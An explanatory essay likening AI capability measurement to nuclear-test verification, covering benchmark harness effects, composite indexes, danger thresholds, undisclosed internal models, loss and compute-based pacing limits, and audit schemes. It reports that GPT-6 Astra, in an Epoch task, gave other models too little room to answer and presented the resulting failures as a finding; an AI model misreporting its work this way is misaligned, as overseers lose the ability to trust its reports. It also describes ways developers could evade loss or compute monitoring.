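In November 2026, physicists appointed by the American company OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of its AI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. According to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, the 1,147-page written version had not yet been released. The checking program, Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so anyone with the file can repeat the check without trusting the company. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, but that usually takes much less work than following the whole argument.

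A proof does not show how many attempts failed first or how much people helped, so outsiders depend on the company's own account of both. A proof also becomes public only if someone publishes it, whereas xenon can leak from a test tunnel against a government's wishes. Earlier that November, a research system from an organisation called PSI used an unreleased model from Anthropic, another American AI company, to prove a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing, as Linford reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026). The published result was good evidence that Anthropic had a powerful model the public had not seen, but outsiders would not have had that evidence if PSI had kept the result to itself.

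### Scores that depend on the set-up

Most evidence about AI capabilities comes from benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks. One benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of puzzle games without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol initially did badly on it, although the model had already solved a longstanding mathematical problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that one setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning and the other condensed long records so that it could continue working.

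The organisation behind the benchmark, ARC Prize, then tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the puzzles to the model and returns its moves. The standard harness let the model keep only the notes it chose to write, while the adapted one also preserved its reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

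| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9 percent figure. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent in the standard harness and 100 percent in the adapted one, which *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) calls a special test setup.

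The headline of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) goes too far, because software that only stores a model's reasoning cannot solve a puzzle. The higher score is good evidence that the model has the ability. The lower score better predicts what people will get if they use the model without that software, but it is poor evidence that the ability is missing, just as the lack of a seismic signal is poor evidence against a test too small for the seismometer to detect.

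### One index, different rankings

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top. Epoch also gave six models tasks from its own work and graded their work by the standard it expects of employees. None met that standard, and Astra averaged 17 points lower than Fable 5.2, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

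Equal scores on the index can represent different levels of capability, just as explosions of equal seismic magnitude can have very different yields in Nevada and Kazakhstan. A model with a higher overall score can also be weaker in a particular area. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering.

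Testing on realistic work does not remove the problem, because someone has to choose the work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. Fable 5.2 came out ahead on Epoch's tasks. Both rankings may be correct for the work they cover.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of Epoch's tests, the best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but the same work from a person would have been rejected or sent back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 did meet the standard on one simple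 task, making a chart, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Where to draw the line

A fission bomb depends on a physical chain reaction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, has no comparable physical marker. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defined it as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judged that Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. ARC Prize's stricter definition requires a system to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so a model could meet Mollick's definition without meeting this one.

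Some nuclear thresholds, such as the 150-kiloton limit, are also set by convention. But the United States and the Soviet Union at least agreed on what a kiloton was and could measure a test's yield.

Companies also set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of the company's two biology thresholds, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* he doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. The most direct test would be to make such a weapon, which nobody can do safely, so evaluators have to rely on substitutes.

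Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) supports his doubt. He found Fable 5.2 no better than a cheaper Claude model for most purposes, but better on difficult, complex or long tasks. A test of easier tasks would not have shown the improvement.

The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 percent of attempts. The chance that it fails every time in a test of 50 attempts is

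0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

so the test will probably find nothing. A user who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. This is most worrying when a computer can recognise success, as it often can in hacking. In biology the user may have to check each attempt in a laboratory, which makes a low success rate much less useful.

### Models known only to their makers

An American plane collected debris from the first Soviet test five days after the explosion. Outsiders can wait much longer for evidence of a new AI model. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published measurements that included three unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, gives their scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. A model from September scored 181.8 and one from November scored 186.3. Fable 5.2, the company's strongest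 public model, was released in November and scored 179.4. The public therefore learned only in December that Anthropic had had a higher-scoring model since September.

The disclosure was part of a debate about what AI companies should measure if they agree to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it leaves out the second stage, in which the model learns from rewards.

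Among OpenAI's older models, GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's index, while o3 had a worse loss of 0.902 but scored 149. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also warned that a developer could make its loss look worse while barely harming the finished model. This would be similar to muffling a nuclear test by setting off the explosion in a cavity.

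Public estimates of how much computing the models required had also typically been too high, Kaplan wrote. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. When American analysts overestimated Soviet yields, legal tests looked like violations. The danger with AI is the opposite, because overestimating the computing makes powerful models seem harder to build in secret than they are. Such errors also matter legally, because California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for regulating the most advanced models.

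A rough calculation shows how large a secret project would have to be. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible figure for an Nvidia H100, then training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

If better methods cut the computing required to a third, about 11,000 chips would be enough.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models might not include the strongest ones, and that what matters is how much computing the dangerous abilities require. His objection is sound, but Kaplan's statement also covers some models that advanced the frontier. A limit fixed at 10²⁶ operations would therefore already miss some important models.

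### Traces of use at scale

A hidden model does little harm or good until someone uses it, and heavy use is harder to conceal because running thousands of copies takes chips, electricity and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that measurements such as power draw may show whether a data centre is developing AI or running finished models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log everything their chips do so auditors can check how much goes into research on more capable models. They concede that the basic scheme would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

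These traces are good evidence of activity but much weaker evidence of what a model can do. Power draw shows how hard the chips are working but not how well the model reasons, just as seismic waves can show the size of an explosion but not whether it was nuclear. Developers can also make training harder to detect by spreading it across many small sites. And if a company uses a model mainly for its own AI research, outsiders may see no product until the next model appears.

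Baker describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency's earlier inspection system concentrated on declared nuclear plants and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a bomb, but the agency still depends mainly on tips from national intelligence services to find hidden sites. For AI, reports from employees may matter just as much as intelligence tips, because employees can know about a model that leaves no sign outside the building.

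The most direct remedy is to let outsiders test unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises independent evaluators the same kind of access that the company's internal risk teams have, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. This resembles the joint experiment of 1988, when American scientists measured a Soviet explosion at the test site. It has the same limitation, because the evaluators need the company's consent and can test only the models they know about.
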